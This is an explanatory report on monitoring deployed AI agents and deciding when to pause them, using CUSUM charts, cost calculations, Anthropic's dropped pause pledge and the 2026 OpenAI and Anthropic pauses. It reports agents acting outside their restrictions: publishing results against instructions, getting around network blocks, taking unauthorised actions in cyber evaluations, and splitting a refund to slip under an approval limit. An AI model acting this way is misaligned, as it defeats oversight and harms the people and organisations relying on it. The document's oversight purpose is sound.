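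A test in February is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it gets a new returns policy in March or a model update in April. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from the real ones, but the tester has to know how they differ, and nobody at the shop knows in advance which complaints will arrive after Christmas.

Wald's test is also poorly suited to ongoing use, because past successes cancel out new failures. If the shop kept adding to the score after acceptance, 3,000 correct tasks would bring it down to about −46. It would then take at least 35 failures to reach the upper limit, even if the agent began failing every task.

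A *CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart* solves this by never letting the score fall below zero, so a new run of failures shows up quickly even after a long clean record. For the same two error rates, the shop can use whole points, adding 91 for each failure and subtracting 1 for each correct task. If the shop sets the alarm at 270 points, four failures within about 90 tasks will trigger it.

| True error rate | Average number of sampled tasks before an alarm | At 100 sampled tasks a day |
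|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 11,600 | about 4 months |
| 2% | about 280 | about 3 days |

The shop therefore gets about three false alarms a year and usually notices a deterioration to 2% within a few days. Raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms but slow detection. The right level depends on how much a false alarm costs and how many wrong refunds the agent can pay in three days.

CUSUM charts restart after each alarm and can run for as long as the agent does, but these averages still depend on tasks being independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a related method that limits false alarms without that assumption. It only requires that, while nothing is wrong, the chance of failure on each task, given everything that happened before, stays at or below the tolerated rate. To keep the risk of any false alarm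 during the period at 5%, the deployer raises an alarm only when the evidence for a higher rate reaches 20 to 1. The deployer has to fix the length of the period in advance, so the shop might start a new one each quarter.

All of these methods depend on someone recognising failures and counting them. Anthropic took weeks to find the faults in Claude Code, partly because users' complaints looked like ordinary variation.

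### Near misses that become normal

A deployer can also notice a warning sign, record it correctly and gradually stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

From 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage. But the shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers came to treat a little damage as expected, and later a little more. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that most of the people involved had not knowingly broken any rules, but had analysed each case, followed the procedures, and gradually moved the boundary of what was acceptable.

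Suppose the shop's agent issues two duplicate payments a day and the bank rejects 98% of them. About once every 25 days, a duplicate goes through and a customer is paid twice. If the number of duplicates rises to 20 a day, this happens every two or three days. But the staff mostly see rejected payments, so they may conclude that the bank is handling the problem and create a folder for the rejection notices. They would then be relying on a safeguard the shop doesn't control, and they may not hear if the bank changes its rules.

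If duplicates rise by 20% a month and the manager always compares the figure with last month's, no single increase may seem worth a meeting, but after a year there are nearly nine times as many duplicates. Comparing each month with the launch would reveal the growth, as long as nobody resets the baseline.

However, organisations often have good reasons to change what they consider normal. Some deviations are harmless, and a shop that investigated every one would have little time for other work. Vaughan also knew the outcome, while the engineers did not. The shop should therefore be able to explain what prevented harm from each deviation it accepts, and whether that would work again. For example, it can check the claim that "the bank rejects duplicates sent within ten minutes, and ours all arrive within two". "It has never caused a problem" describes only the past, and by the rule of three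 it is weak evidence if the deviation has occurred only 40 times.

For this reason, the shop should count a near miss as a failure of whatever was supposed to prevent it, even though no customer lost money. Near misses also provide much more data than cases of harm. With 20 duplicates a day, the shop can detect a doubling of that rate within a day or two, but it would need months to detect it from double payments alone.

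### When better monitoring finds more failures

Closer monitoring reveals more failures, so a deployer that improves its monitoring may appear to get worse. *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), a survey report by Sinch, which sells communications services, found that 74% of organisations with a live customer-communications agent had shut one down or rolled it back because of what Sinch calls a governance failure. The figure was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, which Sinch attributes to closer monitoring. The most common cause of a shutdown or rollback was exposure of personal data, at 31%, followed by invented facts or risk to the brand, at 22%.

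The survey covered 2,527 directors and more senior managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in ten countries and six industries. According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an independent panel supplied the respondents, and Sinch paid for the research. The answers are self-reported, and nobody audited them.

Sinch thinks that organisations with mature safeguards see failures that others miss. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says in a press release that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner" (Sinch, 2026). This is plausible, and it would be a good reason not to treat a low rollback rate as a sign of safety. But Sinch's survey did not compare the failures organisations noticed with those that had occurred, and several other explanations fit the same numbers.

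One possible explanation is exposure. Sinch asked whether organisations had ever rolled back a deployed agent, and those with more agents, or older ones, have had more opportunities to do so. If each agent has the same chance of a rollback every month, an organisation with only about a quarter more agent-months than average would have an 81% chance of at least one rollback, instead of 74%. Sinch reports that in financial services, organisations with more mature safeguards are also further along with deployment, which fits this explanation. But the share of organisations reporting a rollback in that industry is below average, at 69%, so exposure probably isn't the whole explanation.

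The safeguards may also have come after the failure, since an organisation whose agent has leaked customer data has a strong reason to improve them. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) found that 38% of engineering teams with live agents spent most of their time on safeguards, compared with 29% of teams that had not launched. Teams with live agents may do more of this work because of failures after launch, or because a live agent needs more of it.

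Mature safeguards may also make an organisation more willing or able to stop. A company with a stop control and a written limit will roll back more often than one with neither, even if both detect the same failures. A higher rollback rate would then be a good sign, but of how the company responds to failures rather than how well it detects them. Morris mentions "control" as well as monitoring, so he may partly agree.

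Respondents judged for themselves whether their safeguards were "fully mature". Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) reports that in healthcare, 36% of top executives said their organisation had fully mature safeguards, compared with 18% of directors and managers. Technical leaders reported a rollback rate of 78% and business leaders 69%, a wider gap than the seven points between 74% and 81% that Sinch is trying to explain. If technical leaders were also more likely to call their safeguards mature, some of that seven-point difference would come from the respondents' roles.

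Wu's assistant had hundreds of automated checks, but a person reading the output still found most of the silent failures. This is a reason to doubt that adding safeguards always makes failures easier to detect. An organisation could honestly call equally elaborate safeguards mature and still miss silent failures.

Sinch's commercial interest matters most for the remedy it proposes. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) blames poor communications infrastructure, and Sinch sells communications infrastructure. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in the deployment, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables examined. Selecting the strongest of so many correlations tends to exaggerate its size. Sinch also reports that confident organisations had about as many rollbacks as others, so the correlation with confidence doesn't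 help to predict failures.

An outside team could test Sinch's explanation properly by reading the same number of randomly chosen conversations at organisations with strong and weak monitoring. If Sinch is right, the real failure rates would be similar, but the organisations with strong monitoring would already know about more of the failures and have found them sooner. The shop can do a small version of this when it changes its own monitoring, by running the old and new checks side by side for a month to learn how many of the additional failures the old checks would have missed.

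### Telling a sign from an innocent change

Most warning signs also have a harmless explanation. Before accepting that explanation, the deployer should look for evidence that would probably differ depending on whether it is true. For example, clerks' reviews may be short because the clerks are careless or because their cases are easier, but only careless clerks would approve many refunds that a second reader finds wrong.

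A deployer needs less evidence before acting when waiting could do more harm. If an agent's replies have become slightly longer, the manager can watch them for another week, but if the agent has used the bookkeeper's password, it needs attention within minutes. The evidence column in the table lists what would establish each failure, which is often more than a deployer needs before acting.

| Failure | Early sign | Evidence that would establish it | Innocent explanation |
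|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped review | Clerks take two seconds over refunds that used to take two minutes | An unhurried second check of a random sample finds errors that the clerks approved | The refunds are simpler, or a new screen puts everything the clerk needs in one place |
| Missing thresholds | The error rate rises for three weeks, and each meeting ends with a decision to keep watching | Nobody can produce a limit that the shop wrote down before launch, with a person responsible for acting on it | A limit exists in another document, and the agent has not reached it |
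| Lost continuity | The agent opens the returns policy less often, although the shop changed nothing | A rerun of old cases gives worse results than at launch, or a standing rule is missing from the agent's summary | Customers are sending different requests, such as more questions about delivery |
| Ignored costs | The reported savings grow, but the wage bill and the queue stay the same | Tracing 50 completed refunds shows that each costs far more than the plan assumed | Clerks are using the time for useful work that they used to postpone |
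| Excess authority | After a refusal, the agent tries another route to the same data | On a copy of the system, the agent's credentials allow actions that its task never needs | The agent mistyped an order number and then looked the order up by the customer's name |

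## The argument for pausing, and the objections to it

A warning sign can justify a pause even if it may have an innocent explanation, because the deployer usually has to act before it knows which explanation is right. The argument for pausing has four premises:

1. The sign makes a serious fault substantially more probable.
2. Harm grows while the agent stays in use, and some of it is permanent.
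3. A pause costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
4. The deployer will use the pause to learn or repair something.

If all four premises are true, the deployer should pause. But people who object to a pause often reject different premises. An engineer may think the warning sign is noise, while a sales director may accept that something is wrong but think a week without the agent would be worse.

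### How much a sign should change the estimate

Suppose a hotel-booking company has an agent that changes and cancels reservations. The company thinks, based on earlier versions, 5% of such deployments have a serious fault. One morning, the log shows an unusual number of bookings that the agent changed twice within an hour. The company estimates that this happens in 60% of faulty deployments and 6% of sound ones.

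Out of 1,000 deployments, 50 would have a serious fault, and 30 of those would show the warning sign. Of the 950 sound deployments, 57 would also show it. So 30 of the 87 deployments with the sign would be faulty, which means that seeing the sign raises the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 34%.

The increase depends on the ratio of 60% to 6%. A sign that appears in every faulty deployment is useless if it also appears in every sound one. If 20% of sound deployments had many double changes instead of 6%, perhaps because guests often change their minds, the probability would rise to only about 14%.

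Few deployers have figures this good. A company that has run three agents can't know that 5% of deployments are faulty, and if the true figure is 2%, the stronger sign raises the probability of a fault only to about 17%. It is often easier to calculate how strong a sign must be to justify a pause, then judge whether the observed sign is clearly stronger or weaker.

### How harm grows while the agent runs

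If the agent is cancelling the wrong bookings, then each day it runs, more guests arrive to find they have no room. Harm can also grow faster than use, because one error can lead to others. A wrong arrival date in a guest's file may lead the hotel to give the room away, and a clerk may then copy the date into a second booking. After five days, somebody has to correct these errors as well as the original one.

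Other faults do all their damage at once, as in the PocketOS deletion, so a pause can only prevent a second accident. A pause also does little to limit the harm from wrong records that staff keep using after the agent is off.

Leaving a faulty agent running is a worse mistake than pausing a sound one. A pause loses the company some money, but it can restart the agent next week. A faulty agent may cause harm that the company can't repair, such as a guest missing a wedding, even if the company refunds the guest and finds another room.

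### The cost of continuing and the cost of pausing

Suppose a serious fault costs $20,000 a day, mostly for new rooms at short notice. The company needs five days to investigate, whether or not the agent is running, and during a pause it would pay staff $4,000 a day to do the agent's work. If the probability of a fault is 34.5%, continuing has an expected cost of $34,500 (0.345 × 5 × $20,000), while pausing costs $20,000 (5 × $4,000). The company should therefore pause, even though the agent is probably sound.

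If the sign is also common in sound deployments, the probability of a fault is 14%. Continuing then has an expected cost of about $13,600, which is less than the cost of a full pause. The break-even probability is 20%, which is the daily cost of the pause divided by the daily cost of the fault. The length of the investigation doesn't change this threshold, because both costs grow by the day. If 5% of all deployments are faulty, the sign has to be nearly five times as common in faulty deployments as in sound ones to reach that probability. A company that is unsure whether the ratio is eight or ten can pause either way, but if the ratio could be anywhere from three to ten, the company needs better evidence.

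The risk of permanent harm can reverse the result. Suppose a faulty agent also has a 10% chance of disclosing guests' payment details during the five days, at a cost of $500,000. This adds $50,000 to the expected cost of a fault, which makes continuing slightly more expensive than pausing, even with the weaker sign.

A partial pause may be cheaper than either a full pause or no pause. The agent could draft each change for an employee to make. For example, this might cost $1,000 a day and prevent 80% of the harm.

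| | Continue | Full pause | Partial pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of sound deployments show the sign | $34,500 | $20,000 | $11,900 |
| 20% of sound deployments show the sign | $13,600 | $20,000 | $7,700 |
| 20% show it, and a fault may disclose payment details | $20,500 | $20,000 | $9,100 |

The partial pause costs the least in every row, but only because it prevents most of the harm. If it prevented only half, it would cost about $22,200 with the stronger sign, more than a full pause. Until the fault is known, nobody can be confident that a partial pause covers it, which is a good reason to stop everything at first and restore the safe parts later.

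In an expected-cost calculation, a small chance of a huge loss can also equal a certain small loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $500,000 should therefore pause at a lower probability of that loss than the calculation gives.

### What the pause is for

If the company pauses for five days and learns nothing, the probability of a fault is still 34%, so the same calculation favours another five days, and then another. If the company keeps extending the pause, it will have shut the agent down for good without deciding to. More often, somebody loses patience and switches the agent back on, and the company has spent $20,000 to postpone any harm by five days.

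The company should therefore know what it wants to find out before it pauses. It might compare 200 of the double changes with what the guests had asked for. Waiting can also be sensible if a supplier is about to reverse a faulty update.

A quick check may be better done while the agent is still running. Suppose calling in staff costs a flat $3,000 on top of the $4,000 a day, and somebody can examine the double changes in half a day. Pausing for that half day would cost $5,000, while continuing would cause about $3,400 in expected harm. If the fault could disclose payment details, though, the company should probably pause first.

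### Ways a pause can do harm

A paused agent produces no new evidence, and some faults appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests missed and it found only through limited internal use, after which it paused access. A deployer that paused at every warning sign might never learn which signs matter, and its agents could later reach full use with the same faults undiscovered.

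This objection is a strong argument for limited, closely watched use, but a weaker one for continuing at full scale after a warning sign has appeared, because the company already has something to investigate. The hotel company can study the double changes in its log without letting the agent make more. The objection still holds for faults so rare that only months of full-scale use would reveal them.

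Another objection is that the people who take over also make mistakes, perhaps more than they used to if they are tired or out of practice. The company should therefore include in the cost of the pause how much more the staff's mistakes cost than a sound agent's would. In the example with the stronger sign, a full pause is still worthwhile unless this extra cost exceeds about $2,900 a day. Staff also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a faulty agent may repeat one mistake for every guest in the same situation. But if the staff would cancel the wrong booking more often than the faulty agent does, the company should leave the agent on while it looks for the fault.

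Some users may also have no good substitute for the agent. A guest who speaks only Vietnamese may rely on it to change a booking at midnight, when no employee who speaks the language is working. During a pause, another guest may miss a cancellation deadline and lose the deposit because nobody answers the phone. Guests bear these losses, so the company can easily overlook them when deciding whether to pause. It can avoid many of them by extending deadlines and keeping the agent available to guests who need it, with an employee checking each change. The people who depend on an agent most may also be the least able to notice its mistakes, so its faults may harm them most too. If the agent's absence could endanger somebody's health, a full pause is the cautious choice only if a replacement is ready.

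Employees may also miss the agent and start pasting guests' details into a chatbot on their own phones, without the agent's logs and limits. This risk is plausible, given how many developers turned down METR's experiment rather than work without AI. If a fifth of the expected harm continues through such tools, pausing in the example costs about $26,900 in total, which is still less than continuing. If more than about two-fifths continues, pausing costs more than continuing. The company can give employees less reason to find their own tools by leaving them a safer version, such as the agent with read-only access, and telling them when it will decide what happens next.

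Frequent false alarms are harder to deal with. Even with the stronger sign, 57 of the 87 deployments that show it are sound, so the company will find nothing wrong in about two out of three pauses. With the weaker sign, it will find nothing wrong in about six out of seven. After several such pauses, employees may stop reporting signs, and managers may start waiting for proof. Even if each pause was the right decision at the time, together they make the company less likely to act on the next real warning.

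The company can save full pauses for strong signs and respond to weak ones with a quick check or a partial pause. It can also tell staff in advance that most pauses will reveal no fault, and report the findings after each one. This should help, but people who expect false alarms can still tire of them and lose trust. The calculation for a single pause leaves out this loss of trust, so when only money is at stake, a company should pause somewhat less readily than the calculation suggests.

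### When a competitor will not stop

A company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't, but most deployers can count this as another cost of pausing. The hotel company can add lost bookings to its $4,000 a day, and a full pause is still worthwhile after the stronger warning sign if the total stays below about $6,900. These losses may well be small, because few guests choose a hotel for the software that changes their reservation.

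The objection is more serious for developers of the most capable models, because their pause could make other people less safe. Suppose half of a careful developer's customers switch to a competitor during a pause, and the competitor's model causes three times as much harm per customer. Total harm rises to 1.5 times the original level. If only a quarter switch, it falls to 0.75 times the original level. In this simple model, a pause increases total harm if the share of customers who switch, multiplied by the competitor's relative harmfulness, is more than one.

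A warning sign changes this calculation because it shows the careful developer that its own model may be more harmful than it thought. If the developer doubles its estimate of that harm, the competitor's model is only 1.5 times as harmful, and a pause helps even if half the customers switch. Stronger evidence of a fault therefore weakens the objection.

But the model leaves out slower effects. A developer that falls behind may lose researchers, income and influence over regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, attributes to the company the remark "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for similar reasons.

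### Anthropic's pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. It applies to the training and release of whole models, so it is broader than a rule for pausing one deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said this commitment implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

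The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened this to any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added its own competitor exception in April 2025.

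Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials ended. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, Anthropic thought that no company could provide some of the strictest protections alone, and it cited a report by the research institute RAND that calls the highest security standard "currently not possible".

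The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of a problem it expected. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

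Anthropic replaced the pledge with a plan for what it will do regardless of its competitors and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other developers are taking similar precautions. Such conditional commitments could solve the problem of acting alone, but only if developers can check what their competitors are doing.

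Williams and Freund mention another of Anthropic's reasons, which also applies to ordinary deployers. If crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive response, the company has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed it. Likewise, if the hotel company's only response to double changes is a five-day shutdown, the employee who reads the log may be tempted to explain them away. A cheaper first response, such as a partial pause, makes it easier to be honest about the warning sign.

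### The case against dropping the pledge

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn public criticism and possibly the attention of regulators. A pause would also have been credible evidence that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have persuaded governments or competitors to act. They doubt people will react as strongly to a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway.

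They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Many people had believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so they have reason to doubt its new commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has largely given up hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

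Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

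This is a good argument for honesty, but it assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and if they were right, little was lost when Anthropic dropped the pledge. But a pledge is useful mainly because it makes a company more likely to pause when pausing is expensive. Nobody can tell how much difference this one would have made, since Anthropic dropped it before it was tested. Williams and Freund also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

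### Pauses without a pledge

Later revisions have not restored the pledge. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of its commitments require a pause.

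*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic announced, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because AI does much of the work. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. METR had calculated that the company's own figures for the summer implied a pace 1.97 times the earlier one, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The case supports Anthropic's claim that thresholds are ambiguous. Under the changed policy, reaching this threshold now calls for security research, fuller records, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and outside review, but not for a pause.

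Competitors do sometimes pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some training in the summer, in Anthropic's case for several weeks. But both companies had just discovered that their agents had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests, and each could resume whenever it liked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

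On 30 November Anthropic announced another delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as a precaution and not a response to an incident. Reports differ on what the company delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei mentions the paused release and the limits on internal use as separate steps, so the reports may have combined several delays.

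Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier. Legal experts had warned in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that commercial pressure might affect safety decisions that could lower the share price, such as delaying a risky model. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, which suggests that investors do not always punish a pause. But one morning's price is weak evidence, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend.

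In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers need to slow down. He argues that a company can influence competitors by example, because recruits and customers start asking those competitors for the same precautions. Williams and Freund provide some support for this, counting eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. Amodei also concedes that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

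Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But because Anthropic had made no commitment, nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay in advance, including competitors deciding whether to slow down too.

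## How a pause is carried out and lifted

After deciding to pause, a deployer has to stop an agent that may be halfway through a job, then work out what would make it safe to switch back on. OpenAI did both in 2026 with a model its own staff were using, and later described what it had changed before restoring access.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In about May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI said on 20 July that staff used the model only in a limited way and under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its restrictions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior, and the company found it only by monitoring the model in use.

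In one case, the model published results despite instructions to report them only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but a pause could not undo the disclosure because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

OpenAI then paused internal use and turned the failures into new evaluations, so that its tests would be closer to real use, including in length. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in use. OpenAI had also noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them. A deployer that only buys a model can't train it this way and has to make the harness repeat the instructions.

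OpenAI also built a monitor that looks at the whole run. Many controls check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of permitted actions that add up to something nobody would approve. At the kitchenware shop, for example, the agent could split a £90 refund into two payments of £45, each below the £50 limit for approval. A monitor that sees both payments can pause the agent and alert a person. In OpenAI's version, that person is the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false. But the user also wants the task finished, so they may let the run continue even when the alarm was justified.

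To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI published no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether "considerably more" means 60% or 99%. If the replays contained 20 serious actions and the safeguards caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The replays also did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model might not misbehave the same way twice. The severity ratings are open to question too. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed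 out. The shop would count a near miss like that as a failure of its safeguards.

OpenAI did not say what result would have ruled out a restart, and it mentions no outside check. The company built the safeguards, chose the replays, graded the misses and decided that access could resume. The decision may well have been reasonable, since a restart with limited, monitored access needs less evidence than a full release, but OpenAI could have written much the same account if the evidence had been weak.

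The repairs may also have been too narrow. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training, and had not covered every run that used tools. A deployer that repairs one agent during a pause should therefore check where else it uses the same model.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of its cases

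The kitchenware shop has more to sort out, because its agent is serving customers when the pause begins. Suppose a clerk finds the fifteenth wrong refund in the week's sample at two o'clock on a Tuesday. That reaches the shop's threshold, so clerks take over all payments that day and the agent only drafts refunds. The agent has 140 cases open at the time.

The head of customer service first has to check that this scope fits the fault. If the wrong refunds come from a faulty price list, the agent's drafts will be wrong too, and the shop should stop any other agent that reads the list. When nobody knows the cause, starting with a broad pause is safer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped every run of its most advanced models in its research systems that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then considered each type of work separately before letting that work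 resume.

The shop next uses the payment system itself to withdraw the agent's permission to pay. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw kept deleting her emails. The shop then handles each open case according to how far the agent has got with it.

| State of the case | Cases | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the customer to reply | 85 | Sends the reply to a clerk when it arrives |
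| Agent still gathering information | 40 | Lets the agent finish a draft for a clerk to check |
| Refund paid, customer not yet told | 12 | Has a clerk check the amount and write to the customer |
| Payment sent but not confirmed | 3 | Has a clerk ask the bank before anyone pays again |

The three unconfirmed payments are the most urgent, because a clerk who assumes that they failed will pay those customers twice.

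The shop could avoid most of this sorting by giving the agent no new cases and letting it finish the open ones. At an error rate of 3%, the 125 undecided cases would produce about four more wrong refunds, worth roughly £110. Clerks would need about ten hours to handle the same cases from scratch, which costs £150. So letting the agent finish may be cheaper if only money is at stake. But if the agent had sent a customer's address to a stranger, the shop couldn't let it finish any of the open cases.

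If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours before the bank sends it, the clerks can also stop wrong refunds that the agent approved on Monday afternoon. They can't recheck a whole day's refunds at once, so they should start with those that resemble the 15 known errors.

The shop may not have enough clerks for the fallback. The agent still drafts 2,000 decisions a day, and checking them at two minutes each takes 67 hours, which is more than eight clerks can work in a day. If the shop has kept only six clerks, they can check 1,440 drafts a day. Without drafts they could handle only 600 requests, but 560 more customers a day still have to wait. The clerks will be tempted to approve drafts unread, so the manager should tell them that a queue is acceptable during the pause. If the drafts are unreliable too, the shop needs to go back to an earlier version of the agent without the fault, or to the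 clerks' old way of working.

Before anyone repairs or restarts the agent, the shop should copy its logs, instructions, summaries and current working text, and note the versions of the model and harness. The investigator needs these to rerun the failed cases under the same conditions, but a restart may clear the working text, and the supplier may keep its own logs for only a few weeks. The shop should also disable the agent's account instead of deleting it, since deletion may remove the record of what the account did.

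Customers with open cases need to know that a person has taken over and when to expect an answer. Staff need to know which of the agent's earlier decisions they can't rely on. If the fault has affected another organisation, the shop should tell that organisation straight away, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

Someone then has to lead the investigation, preferably a person who gains nothing from an early restart. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some training tasks that the company's automated monitors had flagged, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

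It must be equally clear who can order a stop. Nolan describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule as triggering an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own version staff are expected to pause the activity. Similar uncertainty arose on 20 September, during the training run that got around a network block. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen. Staff were then unsure whether the run was supposed to stop at all, and somebody ended it by hand.

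On the day of the pause, the shop should also write down what evidence would let the agent pay refunds again. It can't design every test before it knows the cause, but it already has a standard, which is an error rate of no more than 2%. It might require the following:

1. The investigator can explain the 15 wrong refunds and reproduce the fault.
2. The repaired agent gets all 15 cases right ten times in a row.
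3. The agent passes the sequential test on other recent requests, which takes 149 cases if it makes no mistakes.
4. The agent handles 100 live requests a day for a week, with a clerk checking every refund, and stays within the limit.

The second requirement includes repeats because an agent can get a case right once by luck. The third guards against a repair that fixes the 15 known cases but breaks others. Even if the agent meets all four requirements, it should return to full use in steps, as in the original launch.

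The shop also needs a date, perhaps two weeks away, on which the head of customer service must restart the agent, extend the pause or end the deployment. If nobody has found the cause by then, the shop could restart the agent with tighter limits, such as a £20 cap on refunds. But it should record that it doesn't know the cause, so that nobody later assumes the problem was fixed.

### The training and testing pauses of August and September 2026

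The best-known pauses of 2026 stopped the training and testing of models, not products in use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that research settings differ from the settings where customers use released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Because the pauses didn't affect products in use, OpenAI and Anthropic had no open customer cases to take over, but they did have to decide what to stop and when to resume.

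| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level | Unauthorised actions by its models on real systems during cyber evaluations | A model in training got around a network restriction |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
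| Length | Two weeks for the models meant for release, longer for other work | Several weeks for the training; not stated for the evaluations | 6 to 11 days |
| Restart condition | Stricter security and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | New monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and manual review of some training tasks | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |

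OpenAI resumed work in stages in August, giving safety and alignment research priority in the move to the more secure systems. OpenAI later said the pause "did not halt all research". The new monitoring requires ongoing extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% for the runs it covers, though this varies a lot. Any deployer that restarts an agent with extra safeguards should recalculate the agent's cost per accepted result.

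Anthropic also restarted in parts. According to Anthropic, most of the training had resumed by 31 August, while some high-risk tasks were waiting for a manual review and others for a better monitor. Outside organisations could again test its unreleased models for cyber capabilities if they followed certain practices, including isolating the test, stating its limits in the prompt and checking that the task has a solution. Checking for a solution matters because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for methods that are not permitted.

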